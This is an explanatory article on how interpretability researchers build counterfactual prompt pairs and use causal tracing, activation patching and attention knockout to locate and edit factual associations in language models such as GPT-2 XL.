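# Counterfactual datasets for locating and editing facts in language models

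## What a stored fact is and why changed inputs help to find it

A counterfactual dataset is a collection of prompts or statements that each differ from an original in one chosen detail. Researchers use these datasets to find the part of a language model that computes a fact, such as which city a landmark is in, and to test methods that overwrite the fact with a false one. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a neural network produces its output. Many of the founding experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used GPT-2 XL, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Whatever the model has stored about the Space Needle being in Seattle is somewhere among those numbers, because it has no table of landmarks and cities.

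### From prompt to prediction

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the words, parts of words and punctuation marks that software splits text into before the model processes it. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model that has learned the fact assigns a high probability to "Seattle".

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies ChatGPT and Claude. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through 48 layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. At "downtown" it can bring in information from "Needle", though never from a token further on, because models of this kind draw only on earlier text. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward layer") then processes each token's vector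 separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, a step that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. After 48 layers, the vector is a running sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel through which the components exchange information. They treat the altered parts in newer models, such as Llama 3's gated MLP layer and DeepSeek-V3's "mixture of experts", as variants of the same components.

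The model predicts "Seattle" from the final vector of the last token, "downtown", a word that does not single out a city. Attention must therefore carry information about the Space Needle from the subject's tokens to the last token. The architecture leaves open whether the model identifies the city before this transfer (while it processes the subject) or after it.

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in downtown, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the test is whether the model supplies the object. "The Space Needle is located in the city of" is another prompt for much the same fact. Seattle is the true object, and any other city an experimenter picks for comparison, such as Paris, is a false object. The notation is a convenience for the experimenter, and the model may not keep the three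 parts separate. "Stored" here means only that the model's weights make it favour the true object when a prompt gives it the subject and relation.

### Why a right answer or a good probe is not enough

A correct completion shows that the fact is somewhere in the weights but gives almost no clue as to where. In a 48-layer model, a prompt of seven tokens produces 336 intermediate vectors, each the result of one attention step and one MLP step, and the output shows only their combined effect. One MLP layer might have produced "Seattle", or twenty components might each have contributed a little. Some of the probability may have nothing to do with the Space Needle, since "in downtown" favours city names whatever the landmark.

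An older way to look inside a model is to train a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal vectors. Suppose a researcher collects the layer 20 vectors for a thousand landmarks and trains a probe to name each landmark's city. If the probe succeeds on landmarks outside its training set, the vectors contain information about location, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that this uncertainty arises because researchers train the probe after the model and score it without using the model's own predictions. The probe may even learn the answers by itself. Hewitt and Liang, whose control experiment Belinkov reviews, gave probes randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only memorise, and found that the more flexible, non-linear probes were good at this as well.

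Elazar and colleagues tested directly whether a language model uses the information that a probe detects. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property, such as part of speech, removed the information it relied on from the model's vectors, and repeated this with new probes. Then they measured how much the model's predictions suffered. According to Belinkov, high probe accuracy did not necessarily go with a large drop in performance. An earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues was more favourable to probes. When they used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a network's internal states, the network did better on sentences designed to test verb agreement. Probes therefore do sometimes find information that a model uses, but a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has done so.

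Recent work has found both information that probes can recover but that doesn't affect a model's output, and the reverse. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count with high accuracy from vectors that no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping vectors changed the prediction even though probes recovered little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's internal states into separate features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the output far more often than deleting the same number that mattered only to the probe. None of these experiments dealt with facts about landmarks, but there is no obvious reason why the results wouldn't apply to facts.

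### Changing the input and restoring one state

The alternative is to intervene by changing only the subject of the prompt, in this case the landmark. The rest of the wording stays the same, including "downtown", which makes city names more likely in both prompts, so any difference in the output must come from the landmark. The difference between the two inputs begins at the subject's tokens and spreads through the later layers.

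To find out which internal states carry the fact, an experimenter runs the model on the changed prompt, restores a single vector from the original run, and lets the rest of the computation continue. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60% with the original prompt, 2% with the changed one, and 22% after the vector is restored. Restoring the vector has recovered 20 of the 58 lost percentage points. A vector that contained the city but had no influence on later layers would recover nothing, and a probe cannot identify such a vector. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing repeats the restoration over tokens and layers.

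The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for asking how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To measure the drug's direct effect, one can hold aspirin intake fixed. The indirect effect is harder, because no variable exists that one could hold fixed to switch the direct effect off. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken with it:

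$$\text{indirect effect} = Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$$

where $Y$ is the patient's outcome, $x$ means treatment, $x^*$ means no treatment, and $Z_x$ is the aspirin intake that treatment would have caused. For an actual patient this is rarely observable. Once a doctor has given the drug to see how much aspirin follows, the patient no longer counts as untreated. Pearl spends much of the paper on the assumptions under which one can estimate the quantity anyway.

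An experimenter can run the same language model on both versions of a prompt and copy any state from one run to the other. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which brought Pearl's method to language models with gender bias as the case. The model continued one of their prompts, "The nurse said that", with "she" at about 22.4% and "he" at about 3.1%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect of the change as the new ratio divided by the old, minus one, which is about 92.6 here. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron (a single number within a vector), they left "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it had taken with "man".

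Vig and colleagues ran this on 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. They found a similar concentration in attention, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers, reproduced the effect of the full set.

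Results like these made it reasonable to look for a small site behind a fact as well. But restoring one state at a time may underrate a component that has a small effect alone and a large one in combination with others. In the neuron experiments on GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. The separate effects of attention heads, by contrast, came close to their joint effect. Barez and colleagues add that a site which tracing identifies may be one of several mechanisms that jointly produce the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* notes that a swap can show that a state matters without showing what information it carries.

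To study bias, Vig and colleagues copied a state from the changed run into the original run. Meng and colleagues used the same framework to study facts, but in their method, causal tracing, they copied a state from the original run into the damaged run. The indirect effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the true object.

### MLP layers as memories

Interventions of this kind identify activations, the temporary values that a model computes for one prompt. To edit a fact permanently one has to change weights, and for that one needs some idea of how weights could hold a fact. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, supplied one. MLP layers, which account for about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, consist of two matrices with a simple non-linear function $f$ between them. Leaving out constant terms, one can write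 the layer's output for an input vector $x$ as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix acts as a key, a pattern that the layer compares with its input. The corresponding row $v_i$ of the second matrix is the value. The better the input matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds to its output.

The algebra holds for any such layer, whether or not its keys and values mean anything. Geva and colleagues examined whether they do in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, found the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to passages about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded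 to surface features such as a shared last word, and those in the upper layers more often responded to topics.

The evidence on values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top token was the one that had actually followed the key's strongest example. In the first ten layers this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to about 3.5%, which is still thousands of times the 0.0004% they give for chance. Single memories also didn't usually determine a layer's output. A typical input activated hundreds of them per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from that of every individual memory.

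This is far from showing that one row of a matrix stores the Space Needle's city, and Meng and colleagues did not assume that one does. They treated the whole second matrix as the memory. The subject produces a key vector spread over many neurons, and multiplying it by the matrix gives a value vector that encodes properties of the subject. On that view, one can change a fact without retraining the model by altering the matrix so that the Space Needle's key returns a different value and other keys return nearly the same values as before. ROME, their editing method, does this in a single layer. The key-value interpretation is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as "one interpretation" of what the layer does.

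### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has two meanings in this literature, sometimes within one paper. Pearl uses it for questions about what the outcome would have been if the input, or one intermediate state, had been different. Replacing "Space Needle" with "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt is a counterfactual in this sense. The weights stay the same, and the changed prompt has its own true answer, Paris. Researchers make such changes to locate a fact.

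Meng and colleagues use "counterfactual assertions" to mean false statements that an editor tries to write into the model, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The prompt still names the Space Needle, but the weights change. Paris, which was the true object of the changed prompt, is now the false object of the edit. The false statement is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training text, so if the model answers "Paris" after the edit, the experimenter can credit the edit rather than something the model had already learned. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact test set from such assertions.

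## Building prompt pairs that differ in one fact

To locate a fact, an experimenter needs a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted prompt, in which the information that decides the answer is missing or different. Two prompts that differ only in that information and call for different answers form a minimal pair. For facts, the usual way to make one is a subject swap, which replaces the subject with another real subject that has the same number of tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) calls this symmetric token replacement and uses the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum as its running example. The main alternative, Gaussian noising, adds random noise to the subject's embeddings (the vectors the model starts from), so it needs no second subject.

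Swapping two names in a prompt is easy. Most of the work is checking the pairs before the experiment, because a badly matched pair still produces results, and the mismatch can't be detected from those results.

### Constructing one pair

Each pair starts with a relation and a template, a sentence with a gap for the subject. For landmarks and their cities, one template gives "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". The template includes "the city of" because both "Paris" and "France" are correct after "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a model that prefers "France" would look as if it doesn't know the city. Both prompts should follow the template word for word, since an opening such as "Tourists in Italy can visit" would point to the answer.

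The two subjects need different objects. The Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are both in Paris, so copying a state between their runs would leave the answer at "Paris" whether or not the state carried information about the city. If the Eiffel Tower is paired with the Colosseum instead, Paris is the true object and Rome the false one. It also helps if the subjects are the same kind of thing, because otherwise the experiment may pick up the difference between, say, a building and a river.

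Neither subject's name should contain the answer to its prompt. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found products such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007" among prompts that asked for the maker. A model can complete those by copying a word from the prompt, so an experiment on them may locate where the model copies the word instead of where it stores the fact.

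The next check is the token count. Copying states between runs, usually called activation patching, keeps each vector at the same layer and token position. If the clean subject has five tokens and the corrupted one has four, every later word comes one position earlier in the corrupted prompt, so the clean vector for "city" is copied onto "of". The vector for the last subject token, where early tracing studies found the strongest mid-layer effects, is copied onto "is".

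Word counts don't reliably show whether two prompts have the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda pair "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The first has eight words and the second seven, yet they have the same number of tokens under GPT-2's tokenizer, the software that splits text for that model. A researcher who wants to use the Colosseum instead should run both complete prompts through the tokenizer of the model under study and compare the results token by token. If the counts differ, choosing another landmark is safest, because lengthening the shorter name can hint at the answer. "The Roman Colosseum", for example, nearly gives it away.

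A prompt pair that passes the checks for GPT-2 needs checking again for a model with a different tokenizer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, excludes Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 from one set of arithmetic experiments because those models split numbers into single digits.

The experiment usually measures only the model's score for the next token, so each object should ideally be a single token. The experimenter should check this with the leading space included, since "Paris" with a space before it is a different token from "Paris" without one. If an object has several tokens, the first tokens of the two objects must at least differ. "New York" and "New Delhi" typically both begin with "New", so the logit difference between their first tokens would be zero whatever the model computed.

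The single-token rule favours well-known cities and companies, because tokenizers tend to reserve single tokens for common strings. One way to avoid this bias is to score the whole name. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) did this in *Memory vs. Context* by taking the probability of the complete continuation, but they too compared only the first token of each name when they examined how the preference between two capitals developed from layer to layer.

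The experimenter then runs both prompts and keeps the pair only if the model's top prediction is "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" for the Colosseum. If the model fails on the clean prompt, there is no correct answer to restore. If it fails on the corrupted prompt, perhaps because it answers "Paris" there too, the swap has removed little and the false object is arbitrary. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small was right on 92% of their sentences about who gave what to whom, but on no more than 9% of their arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, so there is little point in studying how it solves those. A correct answer can still be a lucky guess, so the later dataset PRISM adds filters for guessing.

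Finally, the set should balance relations and answers. If half the prompts ask who made a product, an average over the set mostly describes how the model recalls manufacturers. If Paris is the true object in most pairs, a component that favours "Paris" after any prompt will look as if it recalls locations. Zhang and Nanda dealt with the second problem by using each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, so each object is the true object as often as it is the false one.

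### Three sets of pairs

Zhang and Nanda's own set, PairedFacts, contains 145 pairs. They selected the prompts from CounterFact and Known1000, two datasets by Meng and colleagues, and required the two prompts in each pair to have the same number of tokens and different answers. One pair is about the developers of the Wii MotionPlus and the Chromebook Pixel, and another is about the sports of Honus Wagner and Don Shula. A third is about the continents of the Swiss mountain Schreckhorn and Afghanistan, so even a hand-picked set does not always pair subjects of the same kind.

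On these prompts, GPT-2 XL gives the true object an average probability of 49.0%. The paper's main text calls this figure accuracy, but the appendix gives it as a probability, so it should not be read as the share of prompts the model gets right. The average logit difference between the true and false objects is 6.85, which corresponds to the true object being over 900 times as probable as the false one. The model therefore separates the two objects sharply, even though about half of its probability goes to other words. GPT-J, a model of about 6 billion parameters, does slightly better, with an average probability of 50.1% and an average logit difference of 7.36.

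Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also took their pairs from CounterFact, but used them to train models to predict the result of a patching experiment. One pair consists of "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Both prompts then tell the model to respond only with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown". Listing the possible answers makes a vague continuation such as "the" much less likely, and because the list is identical in both prompts, it does not reveal which answer is right.

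The list of options also changes the task, because the model can copy the answer from the prompt. In the training examples for Llama-3.1-8B, 1,266 of the 1,318 patches at the original prompt's correct option in layers 8 to 15 changed the output. This shows that the model was using the options, although the rate is not a natural one because Li and colleagues selected examples to balance the set. An experimenter who wants to know where a fact is stored may prefer a prompt without the list.

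Li and colleagues also sampled roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged outputs and avoided letting any one combination of token and layer dominate. Most pair-building recipes leave out this balancing. Without it, most patches would have left the output unchanged, while a few combinations would have changed it every time, so a model could have predicted the results from the token and layer alone.

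MIB has no task that asks for the object of a fact triple. Its nearest equivalent is a set of grade-school science questions. The other tasks are arithmetic, simple multiple choice, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", to be completed with "Mary". Its contribution to pair design is a fixed set of counterfactual inputs, which Mueller and colleagues published with the data so that everyone who tests a method uses the same comparisons. In their tests of where a model represents a particular variable, they kept only examples for which the model answered the original and every counterfactual input correctly.

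Mueller and colleagues fixed the inputs because the choice of counterfactual largely defines what an experiment measures. If the changed version of the sentence about Mary and John replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests for components that favor the correct name over a random name. This is narrower than testing how the model produces the correct name. The choice of counterfactual also affects scores. Mueller and colleagues found some sets of components by swapping in states from counterfactual inputs, and these did better than the sets they found using average states. They note that this is expected, because the evaluation also used counterfactual inputs.

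The multiple-choice pairs can show whether a state copied from the changed run carries the position of the correct answer or its label. Suppose the correct answer is the fourth option, labelled D, in the original question and the second option in the changed question, which uses different letters as labels. If the state carries the position, the model should give the label of the second option in the original question. If it carries the label, the model should give the letter of the correct answer in the changed question. With the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, competing explanations often predict the same output.

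### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes the city from Paris to Rome, but it also changes the country, the local language, and the building's age and material. The pair therefore isolates the subject rather than the association between the subject and its city. If restoring a state from the Eiffel Tower run brings back "Paris", that state may hold the city, only the country, or just enough to identify the Eiffel Tower, with later layers supplying the city.

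If the two subjects share more attributes, fewer differences between them could explain a change in the model's output. A landmark in Lyon would keep the country and language fixed while changing the city, provided its name has the right number of tokens and the model knows where it is. The two buildings would still differ in age, material and fame, however, and every extra condition leaves fewer usable pairs.

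*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for testing whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. It covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The 3,552 cities each have a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude, and there are 150 templates for asking about them or mentioning them.

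In one of their examples, the model processes "Paris is in the continent of" while an experimenter replaces part of an internal state with the corresponding part from a prompt about Tokyo. If that part encodes the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same replacement while the model processes "People in Paris speak". If the part encodes only the continent, the answer should still be "French". Huang and colleagues call the success rate on the first kind of test Cause and on the second kind Iso (for isolation), and average them:

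$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

An intervention that did nothing would average 50% on prompts that the model always answers correctly, with a Cause score of 0% and an Iso score of 100%. An intervention that always changed every attribute would also average 50%. Only an average well above 50% is evidence that a method has separated one attribute from the others.

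Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model, at the last token of the entity's name. Replacing the whole vector, as ordinary activation patching does, scored 40.5% on entities held out of training. Sparse autoencoders, which represent a vector using a few features from a large learned set, scored 48.6%. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions within the vector to copy, by training on interventions whose correct result is known. It scored 56.5%, or 60.1% when Huang and colleagues also trained it to leave the other attributes unchanged. That second version scored 65.6% on templates held out of training and needed only about 4% of the vector's dimensions.

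Even the best method separated continent from language but not country from language or latitude from longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five methods that learned from labelled examples, which suggests that the obstacle is in the model's representations and not in a particular method. A plausible explanation for country and language is that a city's country usually indicates its language, so the model may have little need to represent the two separately. This explanation fits latitude and longitude less well, because Huang and colleagues describe them as less correlated than the other pairs they discuss, though both take the same kind of value.

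How well attributes could be separated also depended on the layer. For the country attribute, the improved version of DAS could change the answer fairly reliably from layer 8 onwards, but its Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Swapping states in an early layer is therefore more likely to change several attributes at once. These results come from one model and one token position, and Huang and colleagues note that a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers.

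### False statements inside the prompt

Some researchers put the false object into the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) uses prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with "Apple", which it learned in training, or with "Google", which appears in the prompt.

A subject swap helps to find where the model computes the link between the iPhone and Apple, while the "Redefine" prompt keeps the subject and tests whether the model answers from memory or from the context. A component that matters in this test may only copy "Google" from earlier in the text, or suppress that copying.

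That is close to what Ortu and colleagues reported, according to Dotsinski and colleagues, who repeated the study. Attention contributed more to the outcome than the MLP layers did, and a few attention heads largely decided it. Those heads mainly promoted or suppressed the copied word and left recall of the fact mostly unchanged. In GPT-2 small, when Ortu and colleagues multiplied two heads' attention to the false object by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

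The replication also shows the problem with not checking a model's answers. Ortu and colleagues had said that the model completed their prompts correctly without the added false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues found that the true object was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts in its set. For Pythia 6.9B, a larger model with its own set, the figure was 9,137 of 10,000. For almost half of the GPT-2 prompts, then, the model may not have had a strong memory of the fact to compete with the false statement.

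Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again and reproduced the main results, with GPT-2 small giving the true object 5% of the time before the intervention and 46% after it. But the results depended heavily on the prompts' subject. Two of the 26 subject categories they checked for (vehicles, and computers and electronics) accounted for over half of GPT-2 small's original set. These were mostly the prompts with the maker's name inside the product's name. The intervention made true answers more common than false ones only in those two categories and in internet and telecoms.

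This imbalance may also affect where facts appear to be located. Ortu and colleagues reported that information about the true object appears at the subject's position. In GPT-2 small, Dotsinski and colleagues saw this pattern in prompts about vehicles, but not in prompts about arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely contains the answer. They suspect that the pattern comes from subject names that contain the answer. They did not find the pattern in Pythia 6.9B.

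When a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" replaced the repeated sentence, GPT-2 small gave the true object in 49.8% of cases without any intervention. The comparison is not exact, because the question set was smaller (4,329 prompts) and somewhat different, but rephrasing had roughly the same effect as intervening on attention heads. This suggests that much of the original result came from the model's tendency to finish a repeated sentence in the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the most influential heads raised true answers only from 15% to 22%.

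In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues reported a much broader test of 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. In their main prompts, they stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. They made 47,299 such prompts for 218 countries and added five other relations from an existing dataset. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often. Training after the initial phase had no consistent effect. It made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 rely more on memory and the Qwen3 models rely on it less.

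Fouilhé and colleagues also tested each model's recall without a false statement, which changed how they interpreted some of the results. When the prompt named a false author for a book, small models almost never gave the true one. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the true author without the false statement either, so their answers don't show that the prompt overrode a fact they could recall.

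Even when a model has learned a fact, whether it answers from memory or from the prompt depends heavily on the form of the question and the text before it. Changing only the question's form moved the share of remembered answers by as much as 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80.) Inserting about 128 tokens of text on plant-cell biology between the false capital and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B. The same kind of filler lowered that share in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. A result from a single template is therefore weak evidence of how much a model generally relies on memory rather than context.

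## Tracing a fact through the model step by step

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL and found the strongest unexpected effects in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Much of the later work on locating and editing facts builds on or disputes this result.

### The three runs

The procedure begins with a clean run, in which the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the experimenter saves the vector for every token at every layer.

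The corrupted run uses the same prompt, but the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The other words are unchanged, but the input now contains little information that favours Seattle over any other city.

Next, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run with one state restored, starting from the noisy embeddings and overwriting the vector at one token and one layer with its saved clean version. The model then computes everything after that point normally, from one clean vector and many damaged ones. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, the restored vector contains information that the noise removed and that later layers use. The experimenter does this for every token at every layer, and Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten samples of noise per prompt.

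Two quantities summarise the runs. Let $\mathbb{P}[o]$ be the probability of the true object in the clean run, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run after the experimenter has restored the vector for token $i$ at layer $l$. The total effect is the amount of probability that the corruption removes:

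$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

The indirect effect of a state is the amount that restoring it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

This is Pearl's indirect effect, with the noisy prompt in place of the untreated patient and the clean vector in place of the aspirin.

### Averages over 1,000 known facts

Meng and colleagues selected facts that GPT-2 XL could already complete correctly. They had the model continue prompts from CounterFact, always taking the most probable next token, and kept a text if it named the true object before any other capitalised word. Everything before the object became the prompt. This method ensures that the true object was the model's top prediction, although its average probability was only 27.0% in a random sample of 1,000 such prompts.

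Noise reduced the average probability to 8.47%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, the one for the last subject token at layer 15, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, or about 47% of the loss. (The paper's appendix gives the probability after this restoration as 15.0%, a gain of only 6.5 points. It gives the same 15.0% for an experiment on MLP layers, where the figure fits the main text, so 8.7 is more likely to be correct.) The best layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective vector at the last subject token for each fact, the average probability reached 19.5%, a gain of 11 points, although some of that gain comes from chance because they picked the maximum each time.

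Strong effects appeared in two places, one of which was the late site, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. This effect was expected because the model makes its prediction from the final vector there, and restoring that vector recovers the entire loss.

The early site, in the middle layers at the last subject token, was the new finding. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject comes before the words that make a city the right completion, and GPT-2 XL can't use later words when it processes earlier ones. The vector at the end of "Needle" is therefore the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the city, the architect or the height. If restoring this vector brings back "Seattle", it must contain either the city, among other properties, or enough about the subject's identity for later steps to find the city.

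The figure of 47% for layer 15 isn't the share of a fact stored there, because each layer's vector is a running sum that includes whatever all the earlier layers have added at that token. The indirect effects of different states also overlap. Information from the early site has to pass through the late site to reach the output, so it contributes to the effects measured at both.

Meng and colleagues separated the contributions of MLP layers and attention by restoring only what one type of component adds to the vector. Restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time. The table shows the averages they report and figures calculated directly from them.

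| Restored in the corrupted run | Probability of the true object | Indirect effect (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.47% | 0 | 0% |
| Whole vector at the last subject token, layer 15 | 17.2% | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs at the last subject token, ten layers around layer 17 | 15.0% | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs at the last subject token, ten layers | 10.1% | 1.6 | 9% |
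| Attention outputs at the last token, ten layers around layer 32 | 16.5% | 8.0 | 43% |

MLP layers had about four times the effect of attention at the early site, while attention mattered more at the late site. Ten layers had to be restored at once, which is evidence that the decisive information builds up over many MLP layers. This makes it harder to say that any one of them stores the fact.

The maps for GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked similar, but in both models, attention in the first few layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may store more of the facts in these models. Alternatively, they suggest that the models have to combine the parts of a subject's name within a layer or two because they have fewer layers (28 and 44 instead of 48).

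### Severing the MLP path

Restoring a vector changes everything that later layers compute from it, including the outputs of later MLP layers at the same token. A strong effect at layer 5 could mean that the vector already contains the answer, or that it contains only what later MLP layers need to produce the answer.

Meng and colleagues separated these possibilities by freezing the MLP layers. They recorded what each MLP layer adds at the chosen token in the corrupted run. Then they restored the clean vector at one layer as before, but kept the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their recorded values. The clean vector could still influence the prediction through attention, but not through the MLP layers at that token.

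When Meng and colleagues froze the MLP layers, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. So a clean vector from a low layer helps only if later MLP layers can process it, while a vector from a higher layer already contains most of the information the rest of the model uses. The change happens around layer 18. They saw no comparable change when they froze attention instead.

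The restoration results show that clean MLP outputs are enough to bring back part of the answer, but they can't show whether those outputs are necessary. The severing experiment shows that the effect of a clean low-layer vector depends on the MLP layers above it, so a necessary step of the computation happens in the middle of the network.

### The localised-fact hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that when the model recalls a fact, middle MLP layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and add properties of the subject to it. These additions would accumulate from layer to layer at the last subject token, and attention in higher layers would then copy the result to the last token of the prompt. For the Space Needle, the MLP layers would add "Seattle" along with other properties before the model has processed the word "downtown".

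Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. They based this on a finding from outside the tracing experiments, by Zhao and colleagues, that exchanging the order of a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little. If the conjecture is right, someone editing a fact can choose one middle layer and write the fact there.

Tracing is better evidence of where and in what order the model processes a fact than of whether the MLP layers at the last subject token recall it. Noise on the subject's tokens destroys the subject's identity and everything that depends on it. If those MLP layers merely combined "Space" and "Needle" into one recognisable landmark, and a later component looked up the city, restoring their outputs would still bring back "Seattle". Distinguishing recall from this alternative requires examining what the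 vector at that token contains and what attention takes from it.

### Blocking attention to follow the information

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall facts. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the paper blocks chosen attention connections and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the later token receives nothing directly from the earlier one in that layer. This method, called attention knockout, requires neither noise nor a second prompt.

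The experiment used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model, all of which the model answered correctly. Blocking the last token's access to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60% of its original value. Blocking its access to the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and the layers where this had the most effect came earlier. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before it receives information about the subject.

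Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to facts, because GPT-style models depend heavily on whatever token comes first in the text, and in many prompts that token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first position unblocked, the largest drop for the subject was 40%, but the order of events stayed the same. They also tested which subject tokens mattered in GPT-2 XL. The prediction usually survived if the last prompt token could still draw on the last subject token; otherwise, its probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This agrees with the early site in Meng and colleagues' traces, even though the two methods damage different parts of the computation.

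Blocking a connection in one layer doesn't undo information transfers in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked the connection in several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J), which makes it less likely, but still possible, that the information had already been transferred.

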